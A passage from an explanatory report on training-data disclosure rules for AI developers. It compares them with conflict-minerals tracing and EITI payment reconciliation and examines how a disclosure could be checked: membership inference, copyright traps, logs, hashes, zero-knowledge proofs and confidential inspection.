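| To know whether a model's data includes personal information | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions |
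| To know whether their own name or likeness is in it | Membership access |
| To judge whether the developer collected data from varied sources | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions |
| To judge whether the data represents a population fairly | Partial or full access |
| To protect their own copyrighted work | Membership access |
| To check that the developer followed licensing law | Supply-chain description |
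| To check that particular test questions were not in the training data | Membership access |
| To choose a product whose data workers were fairly paid | Supply-chain description |

Access to the entire dataset does not provide everything that other levels of disclosure do. Someone with the dataset could search it for a novel, but the text would not show whether the developer had a licence or what it paid the people who labelled examples. The EU and California both hoped to help copyright holders, but neither requires membership access, which Shen and colleagues consider necessary for this. They call such a mismatch between a law's aims and its requirements the **specification gap**.

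The EU's list of scraped domains is a partial exception. Owners of listed sites get something close to confirmation that their content was used, but for everyone else the list is no more useful than a general description of the data.

Shen and colleagues also describe an **enforcement gap** between what a law requires and what regulators enforce. They give the example of American food labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the agencies responsible later stopped random sampling. AI developers have a further reason not to comply. An honest disclosure could become evidence in a copyright or privacy lawsuit, so a developer might reasonably prefer the penalty for disclosing too little.

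The **impact gap** is the gap between accurate disclosure and better conduct. After the United States required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because companies ran little risk by over-reporting it. A developer could likewise protect itself by stating that any of its datasets may contain copyrighted material, which wouldn't help anyone else. Customers who object to a developer's methods may also have no alternative if every developer trains on as much of the web as it can.

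For some purposes, a more detailed disclosure would not help much. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving more weight to the under-represented examples, so someone worried about biased results might learn more from testing the finished model.

### What a small publisher could find out

Suppose a small publisher wants to know whether the 3,000 local history articles on its website are in Heron's training data. Heron is the invented model whose developer crawled 2 million domains and listed 200,000 of them.

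The publisher's site is not on the list, so either the crawler never collected it or it is one of the 1.8 million unlisted domains. The publisher can check its server logs for Heron's crawler, which the public summary has to name, and search the public web collection that the summary names. If it finds several visits from the crawler and 2,400 of its articles in the collection, it has good reason to suspect that its work was used, but the developer may have filtered out those pages before training. The publisher also cannot check the unnamed dataset that the developer got from a broker.

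With membership access, the publisher could ask whether its domain appears in the training data. That would be easy to answer, but the answer would miss copies of its articles on other websites. To find those, the publisher would have to submit the articles themselves, and the developer would need a rule for what counts as a match. An exact search would miss an article with a few words changed, while a very loose one would match any two articles that quoted the same sentence. Shen and colleagues note that a simple search for shared word sequences also misses paraphrases and translations. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which models pieced passages together from fragments, reproducing text for which this kind of search found no match in the training data.

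A law giving people the right to ask whether a developer used an article for training would have to define "used" in advance. Otherwise the developer could answer "no" because it had changed the punctuation, or because the article was in its crawl but not in the final training set.

Even if a developer confirmed that it had trained on a publisher's article, the publisher would be worse placed than Tarn's district. The district can multiply a royalty by a percentage and bill the treasury. No comparable formula exists for an article in a training set, and the developer may have been entitled to use it. In the EU, this can depend on whether the publisher had opted out before the developer copied the page, so the confirmation would be much more useful if it included the date of copying. In the United States, it depends largely on whether courts treat the training as fair use. Shen and colleagues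 point out that if they do, knowing what is in the data would not protect the publisher at all.

### Trade secrets and cost

Businesses' objection that the California bill would expose trade secrets has some merit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, let anyone download its R1 model, but outsiders still know little about the data used to train it in mathematics and programming. A competitor with a full list of the sources, their proportions and the filters applied to them could avoid many experiments.

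The objection is strongest for this kind of recipe and much weaker for individual data sources. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that Heron's data includes one local-history site. An oil company that reveals its interest in a field may lose the next block to a rival, but a developer that reveals a website can keep using it. Licences are closer to the oil case, since a competitor could offer more for the same archive or negotiate an exclusive deal. But secrecy about licences makes it harder for newcomers to find out what data they need and what it is worth.

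Even people who want much more disclosure accept that some secrecy is legitimate. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, says in *EU Training Data Transparency* that trade secrets deserve consideration but not "absolute deference". CSPLA (2024), a French advisory body on copyright, argued that the AI Act's text could support disclosure as detailed as a list of the content used, but the European Commission decided against that.

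Cost is a separate objection. Shen and colleagues expect membership access to be expensive, and finer searches need more computing. Searching 9 trillion tokens for approximate copies of an article is a serious engineering task, especially for a small firm. Answering questions about domains should be far cheaper. Heron's developer has to measure and rank all 2 million sites to work out which are in the top 10%, so it would already have the information needed to answer a question about any site outside that group.

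### Answering one request at a time

If publishing the full list would reveal too much, developers could instead answer rightsholders' questions individually. Each publisher would learn only about its own site. A competitor could reconstruct the list by sending millions of questions, but a developer could prevent most of this by making people prove that they control a site, for example by putting a code on one of its pages. Proving who owns a novel or a photograph is harder, but copyright owners already have to do that when they sue.

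For copyright, then, the reply to the trade-secret objection is largely convincing. It is much less so when developers can choose whether to answer, as they can under the Commission's recommendation on unlisted domains. Developers with the most to hide have the least reason to answer, and a publisher that gets no answer learns nothing. The recommendation also covers only scraping, so even a truthful "no" would not rule out that the developer got copies of the publisher's work from a public collection or a broker.

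Two Democratic and two Republican US senators proposed a compulsory version in the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (TRAIN Act, 2025). A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would then have to hand over copies or records identifying the works, which is more than a yes or no. Refusing to answer would hurt the developer instead of the copyright owner because, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a developer that failed to comply would be presumed to have infringed copyright unless it could show otherwise.

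The good-faith requirement could be awkward for small publishers, which would need some reason to suspect a particular developer before they could make a request. A public summary could help by naming a crawler or a public dataset, which wouldn't be proof but might be enough to justify a request. The two kinds of disclosure would therefore work better together than alone.

Representatives Dean and Moran introduced a House version of the bill in January 2026, but neither it nor the Senate version had moved beyond introduction by June, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7209* (2026) and *US Federal Senate Bill SB2455* (2025). Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. In the United Kingdom, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to make developers tell copyright owners about the works they had used. The government resisted, and the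 resulting Data (Use and Access) Act only required ministers to report on copyright and AI, including on disclosure by developers, and gave copyright owners no right to information about the works used.

Requests also leave most of the work to the person asking. A publisher would have to approach every developer separately, and ask again whenever one released a model trained on new data. Trade associations and the societies that collect royalties for authors could do this for their members, much as campaign groups read payment reports for citizens. But nobody could use such requests to find out whether a model's data includes too little of a particular language, or how much the people who labelled the data were paid.

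## Whether companies can trace where their material came from

A developer can answer a publisher's question about an article only if it knows where its training text came from. Companies covered by the conflict minerals rule have had the same problem since 2014, when they first had to report the origin of their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Most couldn't determine the origin, and in 2023 most of those that investigated still couldn't.

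### The four steps of the conflict minerals rule

The SEC's *Disclosing the Use of Conflict Minerals* (2012) sets out what a company has to do each year:

1. **Decide whether the rule applies.** A company must report if it files reports with the SEC and one of the four metals is "necessary to the functionality or production" of something it makes. It must also report if it hires another firm to make the product and has some real influence over the manufacturing. A shop that only puts its own label on a generic kettle does not.
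2. **Inquire into the country of origin.** The company must make a reasonable inquiry, in good faith, into whether its minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or an adjoining country, or from scrap. If it has no reason to think that they came from a mine in the region, it describes the inquiry briefly and stops there.
3. **Carry out due diligence.** If the minerals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, the company must investigate their source and chain of custody, meaning the series of firms that held them. It has to follow a recognised method, which in practice is nearly always the OECD's.
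4. **File a report.** Every company files a short form with the SEC. A company that had to carry out due diligence attaches a longer report on its products, the plants that processed the minerals, the countries of origin and its efforts to identify the mine.

The SEC at first let companies describe a product as "DRC conflict undeterminable" for only two years, or four for smaller companies, so it seems to have expected their ignorance to be temporary. A court case and later staff guidance loosened the requirements on labels and audits, but the four steps remain. The latest reports were due on 1 June 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026).

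### Why smelters became the checkpoint

Ore can leave a mine in a bag with an identifying tag, which lets buyers follow it as far as the exporter. The tag becomes useless once a smelter mixes ore from many bags in one furnace. The OECD (2016) describes tracing as "generally unfeasible after smelting", and its guidance gives companies different duties before and after that point.

Before the metal reaches a smelter, miners, traders and exporters should record the mine, the quantity, the dates, the route and any payments to officials or armed groups. Smelters should keep this information for at least five years and let independent auditors examine how they check their suppliers. Companies further down the supply chain should find out which smelters processed their metal and whether those smelters check their sources properly. An electronics company can do this much more easily than it can find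 out which mine the metal came from.

Smelters also suit this role because there are few of them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and has reported on the rule since it took effect. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last report the law required, describes smelters as a "choke point" in the supply chain. Gabos (2026), in *The Responsible Minerals Initiative*, adds that manufacturers can pressure smelters by acting together but have less influence further upstream.

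Gabos works for the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body with over 500 member companies that runs the main certification programme. Its assessors walk through a plant, interview managers, read documents, verify countries of origin and check a sample of transactions. Plants that pass go on a public list of "conformant" smelters, and those that fail get a plan for correcting the problems. According to the initiative's *Further information about RMAP conformance*, a pass means that the plant had suitable systems for finding and reducing risks at the time of the assessment. A pass is "not a material certification", so it does not guarantee that any given bar of tin is free of conflict minerals.

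The Responsible Minerals Initiative also provides a shared form, the *Conflict Minerals Reporting Template*. A manufacturer sends it to its direct suppliers, who send it to theirs, until it reaches firms that buy from smelters. The suppliers then pass the smelters' names back to the manufacturer, which looks them up on the public list. Suppliers with hundreds of customers can fill in one form instead of hundreds of different questionnaires. GAO estimated that 95% of companies surveyed their suppliers for their 2023 reports, and that 93% of those used this form.

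The results are patchy. Donaldson Company, an American maker of industrial filters, had 1,081 relevant suppliers in 2023, and 63% of them replied. Those suppliers named 352 smelters and refiners, of which 225 were conformant, 7 were going through the process, 29 were non-conformant and 91 did not take part.

Even if every supplier replies, the replies may cover products the customer didn't buy. People in the industry told GAO that some suppliers report on their whole product range. For example, a circuit-board maker that buys solder containing tin from 12 smelters might list all 12 for every customer, even though the boards it sold to one phone company contain tin from only two. The phone company couldn't tell from the list which two smelters supplied its tin.

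Smelters also regard the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive, so some certification programmes publish only a combined list of source countries for all the smelters they cover. A manufacturer can't tell from this list which countries its own smelters buy from, much as a district that sees only its province's total royalties can't tell how much came from its own mine.

The checkpoint also doesn't solve problems earlier in the supply chain. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) points out that smelters mostly rely on documents about where ore came from, which people can forge. Smugglers can also put ore from one mine into another mine's supply chain. Gold is especially hard to trace, and tagging schemes cover less of it than of the other three metals. The OECD's *Session 5*, the description of a 2024 forum session on smelters, notes signs that companies collect too little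 information and act on too little of what they have.

### What companies managed to find out

Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every conflict minerals report that more than 1,300 companies submitted in the first two rounds of filings. They found that 80% of the companies could not determine their minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could declare themselves conflict-free beyond reasonable doubt. *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*, from The Journalist's Resource, puts the share unable to determine origin at 77% in 2014 and 79% in 2015.

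GAO's estimate for 2014 was lower, at 67%, but it came from a sample of filings and had a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. GAO's later reports give separate results for the first inquiry and for due diligence. The table covers the seven years with both figures.

| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Reached a preliminary finding after the first inquiry | Could not determine origin after due diligence |
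|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 67% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 55% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 47% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 61% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 44% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 62% |

The last column includes only companies that carried out due diligence. Its figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Machine Design's *Conflict Minerals in the Supply Chain*. The rest come from GAO's 2016 report, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2019 and 2021), GAO's *Conflict Minerals* on the 2022 filings, and the 2024 report.

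The two figures for 2023 can both be true because a preliminary finding can be very weak. A company has made one even if it concludes only that its minerals "may have" come from the region. Such answers rose from 4% of companies in 2014 to 47% in 2023 and account for most of the improvement in the third column. Due diligence should then produce a firmer answer, but it usually does not.

The final column shows no lasting improvement either. The figure was low in 2020 but back above 60% in 2023. The share of companies doing due diligence also rose, from 78% in 2020 to 94% in 2023. As a share of all companies that filed, those that investigated and still could not determine the origin fell from roughly 53% in 2015 to 34% in 2020, then rose to 58% in 2023.

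Some of these swings may reflect how companies word their reports. GAO found that 35% of companies traced minerals to the region after due diligence in 2018, but only 17% did in 2019. Supply chains are unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

Companies know even less about whether their minerals financed armed groups, which was Congress's concern. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence could not tell. By 2023, 15% said they could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups. Those reports may be true, but a company that suspected its minerals had benefited armed groups would have good reason to choose "unable to determine" instead.

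People disagree about whether companies could have done better. The Journalist's Resource quotes Kim and Davis as finding that businesses "are not dissembling" and cannot be reasonably certain about processes three or more steps away. Companies with large and dispersed supply chains did worse, and spending more on due diligence made no statistically significant difference. But Sarfaty's *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (2015) found that only about 7% of companies reported strong due diligence measures in 2014. *Digging for Transparency*, by Amnesty International and Global Witness, judged that nearly 80% of the companies in a set of 100 reports had failed to check and disclose adequately.

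Both views are probably right about different companies. Many did little, but effort alone often wasn't enough. In GAO's sample of the first filings, 19 companies had received replies from every supplier they surveyed, and 12 of them still could not determine where their minerals came from. Trying was also expensive, taking $709 million and six million staff hours by a 2015 estimate cited in a letter from the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who want the president to end, revise or waive the rule.

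### How an article loses its origin

Text can go through at least as many hands as tin. Suppose the small publisher with 3,000 local history articles has one about a flood in 1911, and the article eventually reaches Heron, the invented model from earlier sections. It might travel like this:

1. **Website.** The page has an address, an author, a date and a copyright notice at the bottom.
2. **Public crawl.** A non-profit's crawler copies the page and stores it with its address and the time of the visit. The crawler also finds the article on a genealogy site that reposted it without permission, and stores that copy under the genealogy site's address.
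3. **Filtered version.** Researchers download the crawl and remove menus and footers, which takes out the copyright notice. They also delete duplicates and happen to keep the genealogy site's copy. The article still has an address, but it is the wrong one.
4. **Purchased dataset.** A data vendor combines the filtered version with forum posts and magazine articles, cuts everything into short passages and sells the result as "regional history, English". It drops the addresses, perhaps because no customer has asked for them or because it would rather not reveal its sources.
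5. **Synthetic rewrite.** Heron's developer uses another model to turn the passages into questions and answers. One answer combines facts from the flood article with facts from two others.
6. **Model.** Training on the answers adjusts Heron's internal numbers. Nothing in the finished model labels a particular number as the result of a particular article.

The record became misleading at the third stage and disappeared at the fourth, before Heron's developer received the text. Even if the developer kept perfect records from then on, it could tell the publisher only which vendor it had paid. Someone could still search the purchased passages for the publisher's sentences, but the rewrite makes them much harder to find.

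Unlike a smelter, the vendor could have kept a record of where its material came from, but chose not to. A web address takes up perhaps 100 bytes, so storing one with a 5-kilobyte article adds about 2% to the file size. A developer could also store a reference to the source passages with each synthetic answer. These records would not correct the genealogy site's false claim to the article, but they would help someone trace its origin.

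Neither disclosure law puts much pressure on vendors to keep that trail. Heron's developer could write the general description the EU template requires without knowing that the publisher exists. In California, it could try naming only the vendor as its source.

### Missing and wrong licences

The best evidence on how much information gets lost comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. Developers use such data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. AI researchers and legal experts traced each dataset to its sources and compared its original licence with the one on popular hosting sites.

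The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. The listed licence was often more permissive than the one the dataset's creator had chosen. The auditors filled many of the gaps by going back to the original papers and code repositories, which contained licence information that was missing from the sites.

Those figures describe the sites as they were in 2023. The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 public datasets and traced their content further back towards its source. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried a ban on commercial use. A developer that read only a dataset's licence would often have missed a restriction on the material inside it.

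Both audits covered public datasets. Datasets sold privately could be better documented, because a paying customer can demand a contract, or less well documented, because outsiders can't check them.

### Could dataset suppliers be AI's smelters?

Dataset suppliers could serve as a checkpoint because many developers use the same large public collections and vendors can sell one dataset to several customers, though this is an inference from mining. An auditor could visit a supplier, trace a sample of passages to their sources, check the licences and opt-outs, and add the supplier to a public list if it passed. Developers would then report which suppliers they used. The Data Provenance Initiative has built a tool that generates "Data Provenance Cards", standard summaries that could be used as a shared reporting form.

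Such an audit could be more exact than an audit of a smelter, where tin can't be traced back through the furnace. If the supplier kept the web addresses, the auditor could trace a single passage to the page it came from.

But much of the data would bypass the checkpoint. Half of Heron's text came from the developer's own crawl, its users and a rival's model. Electronics companies do not usually smelt their own ore, but large AI developers routinely crawl the web themselves, so an auditor would have to inspect the developers too.

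Data suppliers are also harder to pressure than smelters. A smelter that loses its place on the list may lose customers, but the compiler of a free dataset has no sales to lose, and developers can keep using their copies after the compiler withdraws it. Smelters are few partly because they are expensive to build. A handful of programmers can make a new dataset from old ones, so if auditors rejected one supplier, the same text could soon reappear under another name.

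Minerals and training data differ most in what people want to know about them. Congress wanted to cut off armed groups' income, and a smelter that turns away suspicious ore helps with that even if nobody can trace the tin in a particular phone. A similar assurance that a data supplier was careful might satisfy a business customer worried about lawsuits, but a novelist could not learn from it whether her book is in the dataset.

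## How anyone can check that a disclosure is true

Even if a developer keeps good records, outsiders have to trust it to describe them honestly. Revenue transparency depends less on trust, because the EITI's reconciliation compares the companies' figures with the government's.

### Reconciliation, step by step

Tarn, the invented copper mine, owes a 5% royalty on sales of $400 million. Its owner reports paying $20.3 million in royalties for the year, while the treasury reports receiving $18.7 million. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, asks both sides for receipts and bank statements to find out why the figures differ.

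| What the administrator finds | Company's figure | Treasury's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as first reported | $20.3 million | $18.7 million | $1.6 million |
| The company counted a $300,000 licence fee as a royalty | $20.0 million | $18.7 million | $1.3 million |
| The treasury booked a December payment of $1.2 million in January | $20.0 million | $19.9 million | $0.1 million |

The last $100,000 remains unexplained. The company has a bank receipt for it, but the treasury has no record of receiving it. The administrator reports the gap, and someone else has to find out whether a clerk mistyped an account number or an official stole the money.

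Each country decides how small a gap is worth pursuing. The British administrator investigates differences above 1% or £10,000, whichever is lower, according to UK EITI's *Approach and Methodology for Payments Report for 2024*. Under a similar rule in dollars, Tarn's last $100,000 would be well above the limit. Such strictness can waste effort, and EITI's review of country reports (2019) found that many administrators had worked extensively on fairly minor discrepancies.

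Reconciliation is also less thorough than an audit. The British administrator gives no general assurance that the transactions are correct. A senior official at each company approves its figures, and the process otherwise relies on the government's ordinary accounting rules. Companies can also refuse to take part, because the tax authority needs a signed waiver before it can share their records. Of the 74 companies approached for the 2024 report, 20 declined.

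### Who oversees the process, and what happens to countries that fail

In each country, a multi-stakeholder group oversees this work. Under the EITI's requirements, government, companies and civil society each choose their own representatives, and the civil society members must be independent of the other two. The group agrees how to check the figures and publishes records of its discussions. This gives people who distrust the figures a say in how the administrator tests them. But the 2019 review suggested that weak supervision of administrators may have contributed to uneven reports.

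Validation assesses the whole arrangement by scoring each requirement from 0 to 100, then averaging the scores separately for stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact (EITI, 2025). The overall score is the average of those three, plus up to three points for effectiveness and sustainability. A country with averages of 72, 82 and 92 would score between 82 and 85 overall.

| Overall score | Consequence |
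|---|---|
| 80 or more | Next Validation in four to five years |
| 65 to 79 | Next Validation in three to four years |
| 50 to 64 | Next Validation in two to four years |
| Below 50 | Temporary suspension, and another Validation in two to three years |

The EITI suspends a country that scores "poor" on the engagement of government, companies or civil society, whatever its total score. It also suspends countries that publish their data late. Figures for 2023, for example, were due by the end of 2025. A country suspended for more than a year over missing data loses its membership. The EITI can also expel countries that repeatedly fail to make progress, though they may reapply.

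These penalties apply to countries and mostly harm their reputations. The EITI does not fine companies that misreport payments. A country with a high score can also publish wrong figures, because the score only assesses whether its procedures are sound.

### What Nigeria's audits found

The Nigeria Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (NEITI) is responsible for the country's EITI audits, which cover years as far back as 1999. For 2022, oil and gas companies initially reported payments of $19.27 billion, while government bodies reported receiving $13.90 billion, according to NEITI's *Oil and Gas Industry Audit 2022* (2024). Three payments accounted for much of the $5.37 billion gap, which the administrator reduced to $2.4 million.

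| Payment | Companies first reported | Government first reported | Figure after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal withholding tax | $2.45 billion | $0.63 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Petroleum profit tax | $5.21 billion | $3.79 billion | $4.90 billion |
| Oil royalties | $3.99 billion | $3.53 billion | $4.29 billion |

The companies had overstated their withholding tax by almost $1.8 billion, and the government had missed $1.1 billion of profit tax. Both had underreported oil royalties. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor records. Correcting them is still useful, because a government needs to know what it has received before it can tell what is missing.

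The audit's most serious finding was that, by the summer of 2024, companies owed the government about $6.2 billion, including $5 billion in oil royalties and $862 million in penalties for burning off gas. Reconciliation alone can't reveal an unpaid bill, because the company reports paying nothing and the government reports receiving nothing, so their figures match. To find unpaid bills, someone has to compare the payments with what was due.

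The audit appeared in September 2024, nearly two years after the period it covered. According to the EITI, country reports often come out one to two years after the year they cover, so this delay is normal.

### How much Nigeria recovered

Early recoveries were a small part of the debts. The audits for 1999 to 2008 led to the recovery of $443 million of the $2.6 billion owed, or 17%, according to Lay's *Making transparency work for development in Nigeria*. For 2009 to 2011, the EITI reported that $2.4 billion of the $9.8 billion owed was recovered, or 24%. The agency's running total in *NEITI says it has recovered $3 billion underpayments from companies since 2004* (Ukpe, 2021) was only slightly more than those two sums combined.

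The claims from 2022 are harder to believe. On 10 September, Nairametrics' *FG recovers N600 billion from oil firms operating in Nigeria* (2022) reported that the government had recovered 600 billion naira out of a total debt of 2.6 trillion naira. Four days later, its *FG says it has recovered N2.6 trillion revenue from oil companies* (2022) reported that the government had recovered 2.6 trillion naira, the same amount as the total debt, but that companies still owed $2.6 billion.

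In December, NEITI's head put the recovery at $6.477 billion, according to Daily Trust's *FG recovered N2.8trn oil revenue through NEITI's reports* (2022). At the exchange rates in NEITI's audit for that year, this is 2.6 to 2.7 trillion naira, so companies would have repaid essentially everything they owed. Yet the same audit lists $8.264 billion in outstanding company debts from the previous year's report. Some of that may have been new debt, but the claim of nearly complete recovery is doubtful.

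Part of the trouble was that the government's own oil company, the Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC), was among the debtors. The audits found that it owed the government $8.3 billion in 2011, according to the EITI. NNPC had been deducting the cost of fuel subsidies from its payments, and NEITI disputed its right to do so. *NNPC, oil companies yet to remit $22bn, N481bn to Federation Account* (The NEWS, 2018) reported that NNPC and others had still not handed over $22 billion and 482 billion naira identified in the audits for 2010 to 2015.

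The audits can still lead to payments when another body acts on them. In August 2026, during a Senate inquiry into NEITI's findings, Nigeria's anti-corruption agency recovered 115 billion naira and $81 million in overdue levies for the Niger Delta (Tsan, 2026, *EFCC recovers N115bn, $81m NDDC debts from oil companies*). The same month, senators gave four oil companies 48 hours to appear after they did not answer questions about the audits for 2021 to 2023. THISDAY's *Extractives* (2026) complained that such ultimatums often expire with little reporting on what happened next.

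### What matching figures cannot show

Suppose Tarn's owner sells its copper for $400 million to a trading company that it also owns, when an outside buyer would have paid $500 million. The owner then pays a royalty of $20 million instead of $25 million. The payment matches what the treasury receives, so comparing the two figures doesn't reveal that the country has lost $5 million.

Reconciliation can't detect exaggerated costs either, and these reduce taxes on profit. If the tax rate is 30% and Tarn's owner exaggerates its costs by $50 million, it pays $15 million too little. Reconciliation also wouldn't detect a minister who took a bribe to set the royalty at 5% when other mines pay 10%, because both sides would accurately report the payments made under the bad contract.

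The EITI has added requirements that address some of this. Countries must publish contracts signed or amended since January 2021. If the state sells its own oil or minerals, they must disclose the volumes and revenues for each buyer, so others can compare the price with the market price. They must also explain how they monitor project costs. But the EITI only "expects" countries to publish the final results of cost audits, so a country can leave the results out if its multi-stakeholder group discusses the matter and records its reasons.

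### Why a public summary has no second ledger

Most training data has no equivalent of the treasury's figure. The AI Office can demand corrections to a badly completed form, but it does not check for individual works. The European Commission asks developers to report accurately and in good faith, and encourages rightsholders who disagree to use mediation or existing legal remedies.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical language model, leaves the 300 billion tokens it bought from a data broker out of its summary. The rest of the summary could still be complete and consistent, so checking the form would not reveal the omission.

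A summary can be wrong because the developer listed data it did not use or left out data it did use. A developer with something to hide would naturally leave data out, and Shen and colleagues consider such omissions very difficult to detect unless the tester already knows what to look for.

Some facts leave no trace in a model. Querying Heron can't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers, suppliers and others who know the truth.

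### Testing the model

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. It tends to predict text from its training data better than similar text outside that data, so a tester can use its predictions to estimate whether an article was included, a method called membership inference. But models also predict clichés and common phrases well, so stronger tests compare the model with others trained without the article, which is expensive.

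Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest tests of whether a text was in the training data to models with up to 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They measured how often the test ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In practical settings the score stayed below 0.7. At that rate the test would put more than three in ten pairs in the wrong order, which makes it far too unreliable to settle a dispute over whether a model was trained on a particular article.

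A publisher with many articles can get a more reliable result. Suppose a test flags 10% of articles that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not. When the small publisher tests its 3,000 local history articles, it should get about 300 flags if Heron's developer used them all and about 150 if the developer used none. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a difference that large.

But the publisher has to know that the second rate is 5%. To measure it, the publisher needs similar articles that were definitely not in the data. Articles written after Heron's release would qualify, but they may be harder for the model to predict simply because they mention recent events. The test could then detect an article's age instead of its use in training. The publisher also needs the model's word probabilities, which a developer may not make available.

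Prompting a model to reproduce an article doesn't conclusively show whether the article was in its training data either. Shen and colleagues note that a model may have memorised a text that nobody manages to extract, or may reproduce one that it pieced together from fragments.

### Planting text for a model to learn

Planted text, sometimes called a canary or copyright trap, provides a much fairer comparison. The publisher writes 100 random passages, picks one at random to hide on its website, and keeps the other 99 private. There is only a 1% chance that Heron would predict the hidden passage better than all the others by luck.

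Models rarely learn a passage well enough from a few copies for anyone to detect it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on those books. They could not detect medium-length sequences that appeared 100 times, but they could detect longer sequences that appeared 1,000 times, with a score of 0.75 on the same scale as before.

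To get 1,000 copies into the data, the small publisher would have to hide the same nonsense on a third of its pages. A developer that routinely removes duplicates might delete nearly all the copies, and rewriting the data as questions and answers could destroy the rest. The publisher would also have to plant the text before a crawler arrived, so the method can't help with models already trained.

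AI developers are better placed to mark their own output, since they can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that readers do not notice. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers could use watermarks to check whether competitors had trained on their models' output. Heron's data includes 400 billion tokens from a rival's model, and if Heron's developer did not disclose them, the rival might detect the omission. A novelist would have no comparable way to find her book in the data.

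### Using website logs and licence contracts

A website's logs can cast doubt on a developer's public summary, though they cannot prove that the developer trained on the site's pages. If Heron's summary gives March as the end of data collection but hundreds of websites recorded its crawler in June, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. It might say that it discarded the June pages, or that somebody else's crawler was using Heron's name, which is easy to fake.

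Trade associations could combine the logs of thousands of members and look for sites that Heron's crawler copied heavily but the summary does not list. Their combined evidence would be more persuasive than one publisher's complaint. Heron's developer could still reply that it had filtered out most of the text from those sites before ranking domains, which the template does not rule out.

Licences are the closest equivalent to Tarn's royalty, since both sides have a copy of the contract. But in the EU summary, developers only answer yes or no about whether they have licences, which gives outsiders very little to compare with a contract. A publisher with a contract could disprove a "no", but a "yes" is true whether the developer has one licence or 500.

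A confidential reconciliation would be more useful. Developers and publishers could sign waivers, as British oil companies do, and let an administrator match their lists of contracts without publishing names or prices. But it would cover only a small part of the data. About 2% of Heron's tokens (200 billion of 9 trillion) come from its licensed news archive.

### Cryptographic proof

A developer can commit to a dataset by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so the developer couldn't secretly substitute a cleaner dataset later. But the hash does not prove that the developer trained the model on this data.

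One proposed solution, proof-of-learning, requires the developer to save copies of the model during training. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps to check that each copy leads to the next. Shen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues titled *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

A **zero-knowledge proof** could offer much more certainty, because it would let Heron's developer prove mathematically that it trained the model on the dataset behind the hash, without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built to do this. It took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train on trillions of tokens.

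If the cost fell enough, a developer could prove that nothing outside the fixed dataset went into a training run. This would deal with omissions better than any test of the finished model. But it would not establish where the data came from. If the publisher's article about the 1911 flood entered the dataset under a genealogy site's address, the proof would still be valid despite the wrong address.

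### Confidential inspection

Inspectors could instead examine the data under a promise of secrecy, as some American courts have allowed in lawsuits against developers. They would need to read only a sample. The broker's 300 billion tokens make up about 3.3% of Heron's data, so a random sample of 100 equally long passages would have a 97% chance of including at least one from the broker. The inspectors could then ask where that passage came from and whether the summary covers it.

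Sampling would not help the small publisher. If its 3,000 articles average 1,000 tokens each, they make up one part in 3 million of Heron's data, so an inspector would have to search for them directly. Sampling therefore works well for checking the general accuracy of a summary, but not for answering questions from individual rightsholders.

The inspectors also need to know they have been given all the data. Computing records could provide a rough check. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If Heron has 100 billion parameters, training it on 9 trillion tokens would take about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the data centre's records showed 7.2 × 10²⁴, that would be enough to train it on 12 trillion tokens.

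The extra computing might mean that the developer had hidden 3 trillion tokens, used some data twice or restarted a failed run, and inspectors would know to ask which. If the developer rented its computers, the records would also come from another company, so inspectors could compare the disclosure with an outside source. However, the records would show only how much training took place, not what the data contained.

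Finding qualified inspectors may be harder than designing the inspection. Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few AI experts. Regulators could hire outside specialists, as EITI countries hire administrators. If rightsholders and researchers helped choose these specialists and set their instructions, publishers would have more reason to trust findings based on data they could not see.

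## What has been published so far, and how the rules are enforced

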